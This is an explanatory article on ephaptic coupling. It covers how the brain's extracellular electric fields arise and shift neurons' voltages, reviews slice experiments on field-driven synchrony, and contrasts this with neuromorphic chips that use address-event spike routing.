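# Ephaptic coupling and the brain's electromagnetic fields, and whether neuromorphic hardware has anything like them

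## Neurons, extracellular fields and neuromorphic chips

Ephaptic coupling is the effect of the electric field in the brain's fluid on the voltage of the neurons in that fluid. Active neurons drive currents across their membranes, which create voltages in the salty fluid between cells. These voltages affect nearby neurons, whether or not a synapse connects them to the cells that produced the field. Hunt and MacIver (2026), in *A historical review of ephaptic field research*, credit the physiologist Angelique Arvanitaki with the word "ephaptic", which she used in 1942 for the effect of one active nerve fibre on another lying against it. Neuroscientists still disagree about how much ephaptic coupling matters in a healthy brain. The question also matters to engineers, because neuromorphic chips, which are modelled on networks of neurons, copy the connections between neurons but not the fluid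 around them.

### Membrane voltage, spikes and synapses

A neuron has branching input fibres called dendrites, a cell body (the soma) and an output fibre, the axon. Its membrane is a good insulator. Pumps and channels in the membrane keep the inside of a resting cell roughly 65 to 70 millivolts (mV) below the outside. The membrane voltage is the difference between the two sides:

Vm = Vi − Ve

Here Vi is the voltage inside the cell and Ve is the voltage in the fluid just outside it. Simple models of neurons set Ve to zero because it is much smaller than Vi. This makes little difference for most purposes, but it leaves out ephaptic coupling.

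A neuron fires a spike, also called an action potential, when its inputs raise its membrane voltage far enough. Ruffini, Salvador and colleagues (2020), in *Realistic modeling of mesoscopic ephaptic coupling in the human brain*, put the difference between the resting voltage and the firing threshold at about 20 mV, based on cells kept alive in a dish. At threshold, channels open and sodium ions rush in, which drives the voltage up. Potassium ions then flow out and bring it down. The spike lasts less than about two milliseconds. The voltage inside the cell swings by tens of millivolts, but an electrode in the fluid outside it picks up only tens to hundreds of microvolts, according to *Revealing neuronal function through microelectrode array recordings*, a review of recording methods.

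The spike travels down the axon to synapses, the junctions where one neuron acts on the next. At a chemical synapse, it triggers the release of a substance that opens channels in the receiving cell. Excitatory synapses let positive ions in and push the cell towards threshold, while inhibitory ones make it less likely to fire. A neuron has hundreds to tens of thousands of synapses, each linking a particular sender to a particular receiver.

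Some neurons are also connected by gap junctions, channels that let current pass directly from the inside of one cell to the inside of another. This current never enters the surrounding fluid, so gap junctions are not a form of ephaptic coupling. They can still make neighbouring cells fire together without a chemical transmitter. Showing that the field synchronised two neurons therefore requires ruling out gap junctions as well as chemical synapses.

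### How currents leave a voltage in the fluid

*The origin of extracellular fields and currents* (Buzsáki, Anastassiou and Koch, 2012) attributes the field to any current that crosses any membrane. At an excitatory synapse far out on a dendrite, for example, positive ions leave the extracellular fluid and enter the cell. Physiologists call that spot a sink. Charge cannot pile up inside the cell, so an equal current leaves through the membrane somewhere else, often nearer the soma, at a spot called a source. The current then flows through the fluid from source back to sink, completing the circuit. Because the fluid has some resistance, the current produces voltage differences along its path.

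For a single point source in a uniform medium the voltage at distance r is

Ve = I / (4πσr)

where I is the current and σ the conductivity of the tissue. With σ at 0.4 siemens per metre, the value Ruffini and colleagues use for grey matter, one nanoampere produces about 2 microvolts at a tenth of a millimetre. Contributions from different currents simply add. *Multimodal Modeling of Neural Network Activity*, a paper on simulating brain signals, gives 0.1 to 1 mV as the size of spontaneous voltages that experimenters measure in the fluid. To reach that range at the same distance would take some fifty to five hundred one-nanoampere currents, all of the same sign at the same moment.

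In fact it takes more, because every sink is paired with a source. The two form a dipole, and their voltages partly cancel far away. A dipole's voltage falls with the square of the distance, so at ten times the distance it is a hundredth as strong, while a lone source's voltage would be a tenth as strong.

Volume conduction is the spread of current and voltage through conducting tissue, and it can carry signals over long distances. Buzsáki and colleagues cite patients who had one hemisphere of the brain surgically removed, and in whom electrodes over the missing half still picked up signals from elsewhere. In ordinary recordings, the signals from two distant electrodes may rise and fall together because both electrodes pick up the same dipoles, without any interaction between the tissue under one and the tissue under the other. To show that a signal is local, an experimenter has to show that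 it correlates with the firing of local neurons.

This voltage has different names depending on where the electrode is. A fine electrode inside the brain records the local field potential, or LFP, the slow part of the voltage summed over many nearby cells. Buzsáki and colleagues call the term "a regrettable malapropism" because the electrode measures a potential, not a field, but they and others still use it. Electrodes on the surface of the cortex record the electrocorticogram. Electrodes on the scalp record the electroencephalogram, or EEG, which blurs together activity across an area of 10 square centimetres or more and has little visible relation to the firing of individual neurons.

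Although spikes involve stronger currents, synaptic currents usually dominate these slow recordings because they last long enough to add up. Spikes are so brief that those of neighbouring cells seldom overlap. Slower events also have time to recruit more cells, which is one reason slow rhythms tend to be larger than fast ones.

### Alignment and synchrony

The size of the field depends more on how the neurons are arranged and whether they act together than on how active they are. Suppose N cells each form a dipole of the same strength. If the dipoles all point the same way and rise and fall in step, the total is N times one cell's contribution. If their directions or timing are random, most of the contributions cancel, and the total typically grows only as the square root of N. For 10,000 cells, the total is 10,000 times one cell's contribution in the first case and typically about 100 times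 in the second.

The fields of pyramidal cells, the most common neurons of the cortex, add up readily. Each cell has a long, thick dendrite running towards the brain's surface, so its sinks and sources lie far apart, and neighbouring cells are parallel. Neurons with dendrites of equal length in all directions produce much weaker fields, because their sinks and sources surround one another. Ruffini and colleagues compare aligned pyramidal cells to antennas, because the elongated shape that helps a cell generate a field also helps it respond to one.

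The size of the LFP depends partly on how neurons are aligned. In the rodent hippocampus, a region important for memory, the cell bodies occupy only a few rows, and the LFP is large. In the human hippocampus the cell bodies are staggered, so currents leaving one cell body run alongside opposite currents at neighbouring cells' dendrites and cancel them. This partly explains why the LFP is smaller in cats than in rats, and smaller still in primates. But alignment alone does not produce a large field. The cerebellum's large Purkinje cells stand in a single, perfectly regular layer, yet its field is normally tiny. Buzsáki and colleagues attribute this to the cerebellum computing locally, which does not require large numbers of neurons to act together. Large signals appear when something outside the cerebellum imposes a common rhythm on it.

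During deep sleep, the cortex has a slow oscillation in which almost all the neurons in a region alternate between activity and silence together, about once a second or more slowly. Rebollo, Telenczuk and colleagues (2021) describe this rhythm in *Modulation of intercolumnar synchronization by endogenous electric fields in cerebral cortex*. Because the neurons are synchronized, a sleeping brain can have a stronger field than a busy one.

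### Units and typical sizes

The field is the change in Ve per unit distance. Physicists measure it in volts per metre (V/m), and physiologists often use the equivalent unit, millivolts per millimetre (mV/mm). A large pyramidal cell is around a millimetre long, so a field of 1 mV/mm along it means that the extracellular voltage differs by about a millivolt between its two ends.

*Weak Sinusoidal Electric Fields Entrain Spontaneous Ca Transients in the Dendritic Tufts*, a study of rat hippocampal slices, lists electric field strengths that other groups measured in behaving animals. The table adds the figure for epileptic seizures from a 2011 Caltech press release, *Neurobiologists Find that Weak Electrical Fields in the Brain Help Neurons Fire*.

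| Activity | When it occurs | Field (V/m) |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma rhythm (about 30–90 cycles per second) | Mostly waking | 0.5 |
| Slow oscillation | Deep sleep | 1.2 |
| Ripples (brief, very fast bursts) | Quiet rest and sleep | 1–2 |
| Theta rhythm (several cycles per second) | Exploring, dreaming sleep | 2–4 |
| Sharp waves (large single events in the hippocampus) | Quiet rest and sleep | 8–14 |
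| Epileptic seizure | Illness | Up to 100 |

These figures are rough. *Low frequency transcranial electrical stimulation does not entrain sleep rhythms*, a study of patients with electrodes in their brains, cites 1 to 2 V/m for theta, about half the value in the table. Most of the figures come from the rodent hippocampus, where the geometry is unusually favourable to strong fields, and human fields may well be smaller. Ruffini and colleagues, several of whom work for a company that makes brain-stimulation equipment, estimated human fields by computer. In their simplified model of one fold of the cortex, the field was about ten times stronger in the wall containing the active cells than in the facing wall, a few millimetres away at most.

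The everyday field is a volt or a few volts per metre, which is weak for a neuron. *LFPy*, a paper on a program for simulating extracellular voltages, notes that voltage differences between points in the fluid are about a hundredth of the voltage across a membrane, and that the fluid's low resistance generally leaves neighbouring cells electrically decoupled. Buzsáki and colleagues agree that one neuron's spike probably has little effect on the neuron next to it, but they think the case is "very different" when many neurons are active at once. They also acknowledge that the field might be like the sound of the heartbeat, which is useful to a doctor but does nothing for the body.

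### Neuromorphic chips

A neuromorphic chip is an electronic circuit designed to work like neurons and synapses. The approach goes back to Carver Mead's group at Caltech in the late 1980s. According to IEEE's *Neuromorphics*, a transistor running below its normal switching voltage passes a current that depends exponentially on the applied voltage, much like the current through the channels in a neuron's membrane. A few such transistors and a capacitor make a silicon neuron. Charge builds up on the capacitor until it reaches a threshold, and the circuit then emits a pulse. Mixed-signal chips combine these analog neurons with digital circuits that carry the pulses. Fully digital designs, such as IBM's TrueNorth with its 4,096 cores and Intel's Loihi 2, have no analog membrane and calculate each neuron's state as a number. Analog design remains an active field, largely because it saves energy.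 *A Neuromodulable Current-Mode Silicon Neuron for Robust and Adaptive Neuromorphic Systems* (2025) presents a silicon neuron that uses as little as 45 picojoules per spike.

For a comparison with ephaptic coupling, how a spike travels matters more than how a chip produces it. No chip has room for a separate wire between every pair of neurons. *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025) credits Massimo Sivilotti and Misha Mahowald with pioneering the usual solution, address-event representation. When a silicon neuron fires, the chip puts that neuron's identifying number on a shared digital line, and circuits further along look up which synapses should receive the spike. The mixed-signal chip DYNAP-SE1, which *A neuromorphic continuous soil monitoring system for precision irrigation* (2025) applies to farming, has four cores of 256 silicon neurons. Each neuron has 64 small memory blocks, each of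 which can hold one sender's address. By design, a spike affects only the neurons that have its sender's address in memory.

In this scheme, one silicon neuron can affect another only if it has the other's address, however close together they are. In cortex, a neuron's position and orientation determine the field it is exposed to, and a list of its synapses doesn't contain that information. Neighbouring circuits on real chips do have stray electrical effects on each other, but engineers treat these as faults and try to suppress them.

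### Two disputes about the missing field

There are two disputes about whether this difference matters. The first is about function, and experiments can address whether the field changes what neurons do enough that a network without it would compute differently or worse. The second is about experience, and the parties disagree even about what would count as evidence.

Many people who think a chip could in principle have a mind are functionalists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) defines functionalism as the view that what makes something a mental state is the role it plays in a system, not the system's internal constitution. Pain, for instance, would be whatever state tends to be caused by bodily injury and to cause distress, wincing and a wish for it to stop. A being made of silicon could therefore be in pain if one of its states played that role.

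For a functionalist, the missing field matters only if it has a function in the brain, and then any mechanism that performed the same function might replace it. Field theories of consciousness, which identify experience with the brain's electromagnetic field or with patterns in it, leave less room for substitutes. Tamlyn Hunt, co-author of the historical review, writes in a Scientific American opinion article, *Consciousness Might Hide in Our Brain’s Electric Fields*, that field effects may be the primary mechanism of consciousness and that the firing of neurons may matter less. If Hunt is right, a chip could reproduce every spike in a brain and still lack what matters most for experience. Evidence that fields shift the timing of spikes would not establish Hunt's view, because a functionalist can accept that evidence and add the field to what a good copy has to imitate.

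## How an extracellular field changes a neuron's voltage

A neuron's membrane voltage is the voltage inside the cell minus the voltage outside, so a change in the outside voltage can alter it without any channel opening. A field affects the neuron only when the outside voltage differs from one part of the cell to another. If the outside voltage changes equally all around the cell, the inside voltage changes by the same amount and the membrane voltage stays the same.

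### Opposite effects at the two ends

These differences come from the dipoles that active cells form. If a source and a sink carry equal currents I and lie a short distance d apart, the voltage at a much greater distance r is

Ve = I d cos θ / (4πσr²)

Here σ is again the conductivity of the tissue, and θ is the angle between the dipole, which points from sink to source, and the line to the point where the voltage is measured. At a given distance, the voltage is highest directly beyond the source and zero at right angles to the dipole. The field falls with the cube of the distance, faster than the voltage does, so doubling the distance cuts the field to an eighth. One cell's field is therefore tiny a few cell lengths away, and only many parallel cells acting together can influence a distant neuron.

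A uniform field along a straight neuron makes the fluid outside more positive at one end of the cell than at the other. The inside of the cell conducts fairly well, so its voltage varies less along the length and settles near the average of the voltages outside. At the end where the fluid is more positive, the membrane voltage (inside minus outside) drops below its resting value. This hyperpolarisation moves the membrane away from the firing threshold. At the opposite end, the field depolarises the membrane, moving it towards threshold.

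Cable theory, which treats a dendrite or axon as a leaky electrical cable, makes this exact. Goldwyn and Rinzel (2015), in *Neuronal coupling by endogenous electric fields*, write the equation as

cm ∂Vm/∂t = −(Vm − Vrest)/rm + (1/ri) ∂²Vm/∂x² + (1/ri) ∂²Ve/∂x² + iin

The left side is the current that charges the membrane, whose capacitance is cm. The right side includes the leak through the membrane resistance rm, the spread of current along the inside of the cable, which has resistance ri per unit length, and the synaptic input iin. The remaining term, which contains the outside voltage Ve, is the ephaptic one. It acts like a current injected at each point, in proportion to how sharply Ve curves there.

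A uniform field has no curvature, so it acts only at the ends, where the current inside the cable can go no further. For a cable of length l with sealed ends in a steady field E, the equation gives a shift at each end of

ΔV = ± Eλ tanh(l/2λ)

where λ = √(rm/ri) is the space constant, roughly the distance over which a voltage fades along the cable. For a very long cable the shift approaches Eλ, the approximation that Ruffini and colleagues use for human cortex. For a very short one it approaches El/2, half the voltage difference in the fluid between the two ends. If the field crosses the cable at an angle, only the component along the cable counts.

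Pyramidal cells follow this pattern quite closely, even though real neurons have branches. In *Differential polarization of cortical pyramidal neuron dendrites through weak extracellular fields*, a simulation of a reconstructed cell from deep in the cortex, a steady field polarised the long upper dendrites in the opposite direction to the soma and lower dendrites, with the largest effect at the upper tip. *Multi-scale model of axonal and dendritic polarization by transcranial direct current stimulation* reports that the shift at a simulated pyramidal soma followed the cosine of the field's angle. Inhibitory cells were less regular, and some responded most to fields running sideways. A model neuron with a single voltage cannot reproduce any of this, because it has no ends. *Effects of Extracellular Resistance on Neuronal Sensitivity Under Weak Alternating Electric Field*, a modelling paper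 from 2026, gives the minimum as two compartments joined by a resistance, one for the soma and lower dendrites and one for the upper dendrite.

### A field of 3 V/m

The theta rhythm of the rat hippocampus produces fields of about 2 to 4 V/m, so 3 V/m is a reasonable example of a fairly strong natural field. Reato, Rahman and colleagues (2013), in *Effects of weak transcranial alternating current stimulation on brain activity*, a review of animal experiments, put the shift at the soma at no more than 0.2 mV for each volt per metre. Ruffini and colleagues give a range of 0.1 to 0.2 mV. The shift is then

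3 V/m × 0.1 to 0.2 mV per V/m = 0.3 to 0.6 mV

A resting neuron needs about 20 mV of depolarization to reach threshold, so the field supplies 1.5 to 3 per cent of that. At the same sensitivity, a field would need to be at least 100 V/m to fire a resting neuron on its own, and fields in the brain reach that strength only during a seizure, if at all.

The tips of the dendrites shift more than the soma does. For a cell 1 mm long with a space constant of 0.5 mm, the cable formula gives about 1.1 mV at each end. The shift shrinks as the field alternates faster, because the membrane takes time to charge. Reato and colleagues cite measured shifts in hippocampal cells of 0.18 mV per V/m for a steady field and 0.07 mV per V/m at 50 cycles per second. A gamma-rhythm field of 0.5 V/m would therefore shift the voltage by less than 0.04 mV.

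A theta-sized field changes a neuron's voltage by about as much as the cell's own noise does, and by much less than synapses do in a living brain. *Immediate neurophysiological effects of transcranial electrical stimulation* (Liu, Vöröslakos and colleagues, 2018) puts the noise that one type of cortical pyramidal cell generates without any synaptic input at 0.2 to 0.4 mV.

### From a small voltage to a different spike time

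Neurons in an active brain spend much of their time on the way to threshold, and there a small shift can make a difference. If a neuron's voltage is climbing steadily at a rate s, an extra depolarisation ΔV brings the next spike forward by

Δt = ΔV / s

If a field raises a neuron's voltage by 0.5 mV while strong input is driving it up by 1 mV per millisecond, the next spike comes half a millisecond early. If weak input is raising the voltage by only 0.05 mV per millisecond, the spike comes 10 milliseconds early, which is 8% of a 125-millisecond theta cycle. When the field reverses, it delays spikes by similar amounts. Over many cycles, a neuron can fire as many spikes as before but bunch them in one part of the rhythm. In the simulations in *The Effect of Spatially Inhomogeneous Extracellular Electric Fields on Neurons*, fields like those of theta rhythms and sharp waves greatly affected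 spike timing.

There is no field strength below which the effect is strictly zero. Liu and colleagues point out that the field's contribution adds to that of the synapses, so even a very weak field may make a neuron fire if it is already just short of threshold. But which neurons are that close to threshold changes from moment to moment, so the effect of a weak field on any one cell is hard to reproduce.

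The same shift can affect a network much more than a single cell, because the field pushes many cells the same way at once while much of their noise is independent. If 1,000 neurons each have independent noise of 0.3 mV, their average fluctuates by only about 0.01 mV, and a shared shift of 0.2 mV is about twenty times larger. This example overstates the advantage, since neurons with common inputs also share some of their noise, but it shows why one cell's response is a poor guide to a population's. If the cells also excite one another, those that fire early make others fire sooner, which amplifies the effect.

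The size and direction of a field's effect depend on the network. Reato and colleagues compare two rhythms. In the slow oscillation of deep sleep, the cells recover during each silent phase until a single spike may be enough to restart the whole network. A small depolarisation at that point can end the silent phase early. It has much less effect on the end of the active phase, which comes when the cells have used up their resources. Gamma rhythms depend on a balance between excitatory and inhibitory cells. A field that alternates at the gamma rhythm's own frequency aligns the excitatory cells' spikes more closely, so they excite the inhibitory cells more strongly. The resulting inhibition can suppress the next cycle altogether, leaving a rhythm at half the frequency. Inhibition can also cancel the field's effect.

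### Goldwyn and Rinzel's model

So far, the field was applied to a neuron from outside. In ephaptic coupling, neurons generate the field that acts on them. Goldwyn and Rinzel built a model that includes both the neurons' effect on the field and the field's effect on the neurons. It represents the neurons as N identical, parallel cables that all receive the same input. Because the cables behave alike, current in the surrounding fluid flows mainly along them rather than between them, so the fluid can be treated as one more cable.

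Current that flows one way inside the cells has to return the other way through the fluid. The strength of the coupling depends on the resistance of that return path, re per unit length, compared with the resistance of the N interiors side by side, ri/N. Their ratio is the coupling number κ = N re/ri, which the two authors rewrite as

κ = ρδ / (1 − δ)

Here ρ is the resistivity of the extracellular space divided by that of the cell interior, and δ is the fraction of the tissue's cross-section that the cells fill. Models of brain tissue generally use values of ρ between about 1 and 4. Tightly packed cells leave little room for fluid, so the return path has a high resistance and the same current produces larger voltages outside the cells. Standard cable theory corresponds to κ = 0.

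They applied this to the medial superior olive, a group of neurons in the brainstem that helps to locate sounds by comparing the arrival times of signals from the two ears. Each neuron has one dendrite on either side of its soma, and each dendrite receives input from one ear. The neurons lie roughly parallel, and sounds evoke voltages of a millivolt or more in the fluid around them. Anatomical measurements in gerbils suggest that the somas fill about 70 per cent of the cross-section and the thin dendrites only 3.8 per cent. Nobody had measured the resistivity of the fluid there, so Goldwyn and Rinzel assumed a ρ of 3:

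Around the somas: κ = 3 × 0.7 / 0.3 = 7

Around the dendrites: κ = 3 × 0.038 / 0.962 ≈ 0.12

The coupling number can thus differ almost sixtyfold between two parts of the same cell.

The model includes a test neuron that receives no synaptic input, which isolates the effect of the field. In a simplified version with plain cables and κ = 1, an input that depolarised the population by at most 12 mV produced a voltage of about 2 mV in the fluid. This depolarised the test neuron by about 2.5 mV near the site of the input and hyperpolarised it by about 1 mV further along. Cells with long space constants generated stronger fields and responded more strongly to them. In the brainstem version, input to one dendrite of every cell in the population changed the test neuron's voltage by up to about 1 mV.

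Goldwyn and Rinzel then gave the test neuron synaptic input and a site where spikes start. The field raised the input needed for a spike by about 10 per cent when this site was next to the soma, and lowered it by about 10 per cent when the site was about 100 micrometres away, where the outside voltage was different. When signals from the two ears arrived together, the neuron fired 166 times a second without the field. With the field, it fired 159 times a second if the spike site was near the soma and 174 times if it was further out. The same field can therefore inhibit or excite a neuron, depending on where its spikes start.

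These results come from favourable assumptions. All the cells in the population receive identical, synchronised input, which largely prevents their fields from cancelling, and the model leaves out inhibitory synapses. Because the cells are synchronised from the start, the simulations can't show that a field would synchronise cells that weren't already synchronised. Goldwyn and Rinzel describe their simulations as a proof of principle and say they cannot yet identify a function for ephaptic coupling in this part of the brain.

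### Touching fibres, whole populations and drifting ions

The idea that one nerve can affect another electrically dates from the nineteenth century, when Emil du Bois-Reymond showed that activity in one nerve could make an adjacent nerve fire. Katz and Schmitt (1940), in *Electric interaction between two adjacent nerve fibres*, studied the effect between single fibres. An impulse in one fibre affects the neighbouring fibre only slightly, but impulses travelling along parallel fibres at the same time can synchronise. Arvanitaki's 1942 experiments also used fibres in contact, but Goldwyn and Rinzel quote her as having "no doubt" that a cell in the middle of a cluster could influence its neighbours in the same way.

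When an impulse travels along an axon, the active stretch is a current sink, with current sources ahead of it and behind it. A resting fibre touching the axon therefore lies next to a source, then the sink, then a source again as the impulse passes, so it hyperpolarises, depolarises and hyperpolarises again. Markin's *Electrical interaction of parallel non-myelinated nerve fibres-III. Interaction in bundles* derived this sequence mathematically for impulses running along several fibres together. Under some conditions, the depolarisation passes threshold and triggers an impulse in the resting fibre.

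Population effects operate on a larger scale than coupling between touching axons. Ruffini and colleagues use the physiologist John Jefferys's definition, in which many synchronised neurons produce large fields that alter the excitability of suitably oriented neurons that are not close neighbours. This requires synchrony and alignment but not contact. Even strong evidence for coupling between touching axons is therefore only weak evidence that fields coordinate a whole region of cortex. Many theories about the function of ephaptic coupling, and most that link it to consciousness, depend on population effects.

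Neurons also affect one another by changing the composition of the fluid around them. Each spike releases potassium, and when potassium builds up outside a cell, the cell depolarises. Some authors call this ephaptic too, but the potassium has to diffuse from one cell to the next. In plain water that takes roughly 25 milliseconds over 10 micrometres and a few seconds over 100 micrometres, and it takes longer in the narrow gaps between cells. The electric field changes across all these distances effectively at once.

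*Diffusion-mediated nonlinear coupling drives ephaptic synchronization and Cross-Frequency Coordination*, a 2026 preprint, argues that diffusion can synchronise neurons even though the ions from a single spike seem too few to influence a neighbour. In its model, the cells are already firing rhythmically, and the voltage-dependent channels in their membranes amplify very small disturbances. The model represents the strength of diffusion with a single parameter, which is enough to produce synchrony, and even cells with different natural firing rates settle into a stable relationship. The synchronised network also blocks weak inputs and lets strong ones through. The result is theoretical and concerns ions, not the field. Experiments on the field still need to rule out diffusion, because neurons that synchronise after every synapse and gap junction has been blocked may be responding to potassium.

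### Near-static fields, not radio waves

At every moment, the brain's electromagnetic field is almost exactly the one that steady currents of the same strength would produce. Physicists therefore call it quasi-static, and the formulas above contain no term for travel time. In a radio wave, changing electric and magnetic fields sustain each other and carry energy away from the antenna, but this effect is negligible at distances much shorter than the wavelength. The synchronised activity of large groups of neurons lies mostly below about 100 cycles per second. A wave of that frequency would be 3,000 kilometres long in empty space and, because tissue conducts, about 500 metres long in grey matter. The brain is less than a thousandth of that length.

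Ruffini and colleagues stress that such fields offer neurons a fast, direct way to interact. The field reaches a neuron with almost no delay, but its effect takes milliseconds to develop because the membrane has to charge. The field also can't carry detailed messages to chosen cells. It reaches every neuron in the area, and its effect on each depends on that neuron's position, shape and state.

### Five tests for field-level coupling

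Many devices have parts that influence one another electrically, but this alone does not make them ephaptic. In field-level coupling, many units jointly set the state of a shared medium, which in turn affects them. The mechanism in the brain suggests five tests for this kind of coupling.

1. **Many units generate the influence.** Two touching axons fail this test, and so does an electrode that an experimenter controls.
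2. **It spreads without dedicated wires.** Synapses and gap junctions fail, because each joins particular cells.
3. **It depends on distance and orientation.** In the brain, orientation counts twice, once for the cells that produce the field and once for those that respond. Diffusing potassium depends on distance but hardly on orientation, so it passes only in part.
4. **It acts back on the units that generate it.** An EEG electrode picks up the brain's field, but the recording does nothing to the neurons.
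5. **It changes the units' collective behaviour.** Shifting each unit's voltage slightly is not enough. The units must fire at different times relative to one another, or settle into a different rhythm, than they would without the influence.

For populations of aligned neurons, the first four follow from the physics and from the measured sensitivity of cells to weak fields. The fifth depends on how strongly the network amplifies the effect, which only experiments can determine.

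## Laboratory evidence that the brain's own fields alter firing and synchrony

In a living brain, it is hard to tell whether fields change the timing of spikes, because the synaptic currents that drive neurons also produce the field. If a neuron's spikes coincide with a rhythm in the local field potential (LFP), synaptic currents may have caused both the spikes and the rhythm. Most of the direct evidence therefore comes from slices, pieces of brain tissue a fraction of a millimetre thick that experimenters keep alive in warm, oxygenated fluid. In a slice, they can block the synapses with drugs, apply an external field or cut the tissue in two.

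### Single cells in an applied field

In 2011 Costas Anastassiou and colleagues placed up to 12 fine glass electrodes in and around pyramidal cells in slices of rat cortex. One electrode, typically 50 to 150 micrometres from the cell body, passed a weak alternating current into the fluid to imitate a local field potential (LFP). Others recorded the voltage inside the cell and at several points just outside it, so the group could calculate the voltage across the membrane. The group blocked the synapses with drugs. Gap junctions are rare between these cells, and the recordings contained none of the small blips that gap junctions cause.

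Fields of about 0.7 to 6 V/m changed the membrane voltage by less than 0.5 mV, far too little to fire a resting cell. When a steady injected current kept each of 25 cells firing a few times a second, adding the field changed the timing of the spikes but not their number. When the field alternated once a second, even the weakest one, 0.74 V/m, drew spikes towards one part of the cycle. The effect was still present at 8 cycles per second, but at 30 only the strongest field, about 5.6 V/m, had a detectable effect.

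One measure of this bunching runs from 0, for spikes spread evenly over the cycle, to 1, for spikes that all fall at the same point. At one cycle per second, it rose from 0.046 in the weakest field to 0.145 in the strongest. If the firing rate varies smoothly over the cycle, 0.145 means about 1.8 times as many spikes at the favoured point as at the opposite one. With nearly 3,000 spikes, this bunching is statistically clear, but the cells were far from locked to the rhythm.

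The group also recorded from four neighbouring cells at once. Spikes from all four shifted towards the same part of the cycle, and the shift was statistically significant at two of the four field strengths. The cells were thus partly synchronised with no working synapse between them. This shows that neurons respond to fields of natural strength. But the cells were following a common signal from an electrode, so the experiment does not show whether neurons can synchronise one another by generating such fields.

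### Feeding a slice's activity back to it

Flavio Fröhlich and David McCormick came closer to a closed loop in *Endogenous electric fields may guide neocortical network activity* (2010). They used slices of ferret visual cortex, which produce the slow oscillation of deep sleep without stimulation. This oscillation alternates between active Up states and silent Down states. Reato and colleagues report that constant fields of 0.5 to 4 V/m made the Up states more frequent. Fields that alternated at the slice's own frequency made them more regular. Fröhlich and McCormick also strengthened the rhythm by applying field waveforms they had recorded in living animals.

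*Rational design of transcranial current stimulation (TCS) through mechanistic insights* (Fröhlich and Schmidt, 2013) describes the feedback experiment, in which a computer monitored the slice's firing and applied a field that rose and fell with it in real time. The Up states came at more regular intervals when the field had the polarity that natural fields are thought to have, and at more variable intervals when the polarity was reversed. In Scientific American's *Cortical Call Out*, McCormick compares the first case to a football crowd that hears recorded cheering over the loudspeakers and cheers along with it.

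Because the natural field was present throughout, the first result shows only that adding to it makes a difference. The reversed-field result is more informative, but its interpretation depends on the field's strength. If the applied field only cancelled the slice's own field, the lost regularity had come from the natural field. If it was stronger, it left a net field in the opposite direction, which could disrupt the rhythm even if the natural field had no effect. *Network Desynchronization with Sine Waves*, a 2025 study that recorded from 37 cortical slices, reports that alternating fields can disrupt synchrony as well as increase it, depending on their strength and frequency.

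### Waves across a cut hippocampus

In *Slow periodic activity in the longitudinal hippocampal slice can self-propagate non-synaptically* (2018), Chia-Chu Chiang and colleagues studied a field that the tissue produced itself. Slices of mouse hippocampus generated slow waves, fewer than one a second, that travelled at about 0.1 metres per second. The waves travelled at the same speed when drugs blocked the chemical synapses and gap junctions.

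Durand's *Neural WiFi* is the laboratory's own account of the work. The group built a circuit that measured the field at one spot in the slice and applied an opposing field to hold it at zero. The wave stopped at that spot. Applied fields of 1 to 5 V/m, similar to those the tissue produced, changed the wave's speed. When the group then cut the slice completely, waves still crossed gaps of up to 400 micrometres. The news article *Shocking discovery reveals that the brain can communicate wirelessly* quotes a passage explaining that the group checked the cut by pulling the two pieces apart, seeing a clear gap under the microscope and pushing them together again. Reviewers at The Journal of Physiology asked for further experiments before accepting the paper, according to Technology Networks' *Discovering a new form of communication in the brain*.

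A wave that crosses a cut is not necessarily carried by the field. In 2001 Durand and other colleagues reported that epileptic activity could cross a complete cut in rat hippocampus. They attributed this to potassium, because the activity moved at about the speed of a slow potassium wave. The later waves moved at 0.1 metres per second, or a millimetre every 10 milliseconds, which is much too fast for potassium, since it needs seconds to diffuse a tenth of a millimetre.

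It is harder to explain how such a weak field could make a neuron fire. Even a field of 5 V/m shifts the soma's membrane potential by only about 1 mV, a twentieth of what a resting cell needs. The cells ahead of the wave must therefore have been very close to firing, or something in them must have amplified the shift. A commentary by Dickson, quoted in *New form of neural communication at a distance* (Bownds, 2019), attributes the wave to dendritic calcium spikes that depend on NMDA receptors. The channels of these receptors pass more current as the membrane depolarises, so they can turn a small depolarisation into a large one. In some of the experiments, the laboratory blocked synapses by removing calcium from the fluid, which also makes neurons easier to excite. The results are good evidence that a field can carry a wave through tissue in this state, but weaker evidence that it can do so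 in tissue where most cells are further from threshold.

*Subthreshold Oscillating Waves in Neural Tissue Propagate by Volume Conduction* extends the finding to faster rhythms. Laser stimulation set off oscillations of 5 to 50 cycles per second in six hippocampal slices, and these also crossed a cut at about 0.1 metres per second. Pure volume conduction would have no measurable delay over such a distance, so the delay suggests, despite the paper's title, that cells along the way had to respond before the wave moved on.

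### Two cortical rhythms separated by a cut

Rebollo and colleagues asked whether one piece of cortex could change the rhythm of another through the field alone. They used 0.4 mm thick slices of ferret visual cortex, which produced an Up state about once every four seconds. They cut each slice in two with a scalpel, at right angles to the cortical layers, and the halves stayed pressed together. The halves then oscillated independently, while 16 electrodes recorded from both.

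The group controlled one half by puffing tiny amounts of glutamate, an excitatory transmitter, onto it. Each puff set off an Up state, so the group could speed up or slow down that half and observe the effect on the other. In one slice, the untreated half began at 0.43 Up states per second. It rose to 0.77 when the treated half ran at 0.66, and fell to 0.23 when the treated half ran at 0.33. These changes took about 17 seconds on average, and the two frequencies never quite matched. Rebollo and colleagues call this loose synchronisation.

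They detected the effect in 10 of the 16 slices they tested. Across 15 changes of frequency in those 10 slices, the size of the change on the treated side accounted for 42 per cent of the variation on the other side. Because this figure leaves out the six slices that showed no effect, it probably overstates how closely one half of a typical slice follows the other. The effect is also much weaker than the one in the hippocampus. If the field in these slices fired cells across a cut as readily as Chiang's waves did, each Up state should have started another on the far side, and the halves would not have had independent rhythms.

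Each Up state did leave a small voltage wave in the other half. In five slices the group placed a strip of Teflon between the halves to stop glutamate and potassium from crossing. The wave still appeared 1.5 mm from its origin, at 9 per cent of its original size, which was not significantly different from the 4.3 per cent measured without the strip. Teflon blocks electric current too, so the field must have gone around it. The group also treated the receiving tissue with tetrodotoxin, a poison that stops neurons from firing. The wave was about as large there as in untreated tissue at the same distance across a cut, so it did not depend on local activity. During drug-induced seizure-like activity, waves crossed at about 390 millimetres per second, nearly 50 times the highest speed the group cites for potassium.

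These controls show that a field reached the other half, but not that the field changed that half's rhythm. Rebollo and colleagues do not report repeating the frequency test with the Teflon in place. That matters because the frequency took 17 seconds to change. In that time potassium could diffuse about a quarter of a millimetre through water and somewhat less through tissue, which is still far enough to reach cells just across a cut between two touching halves.

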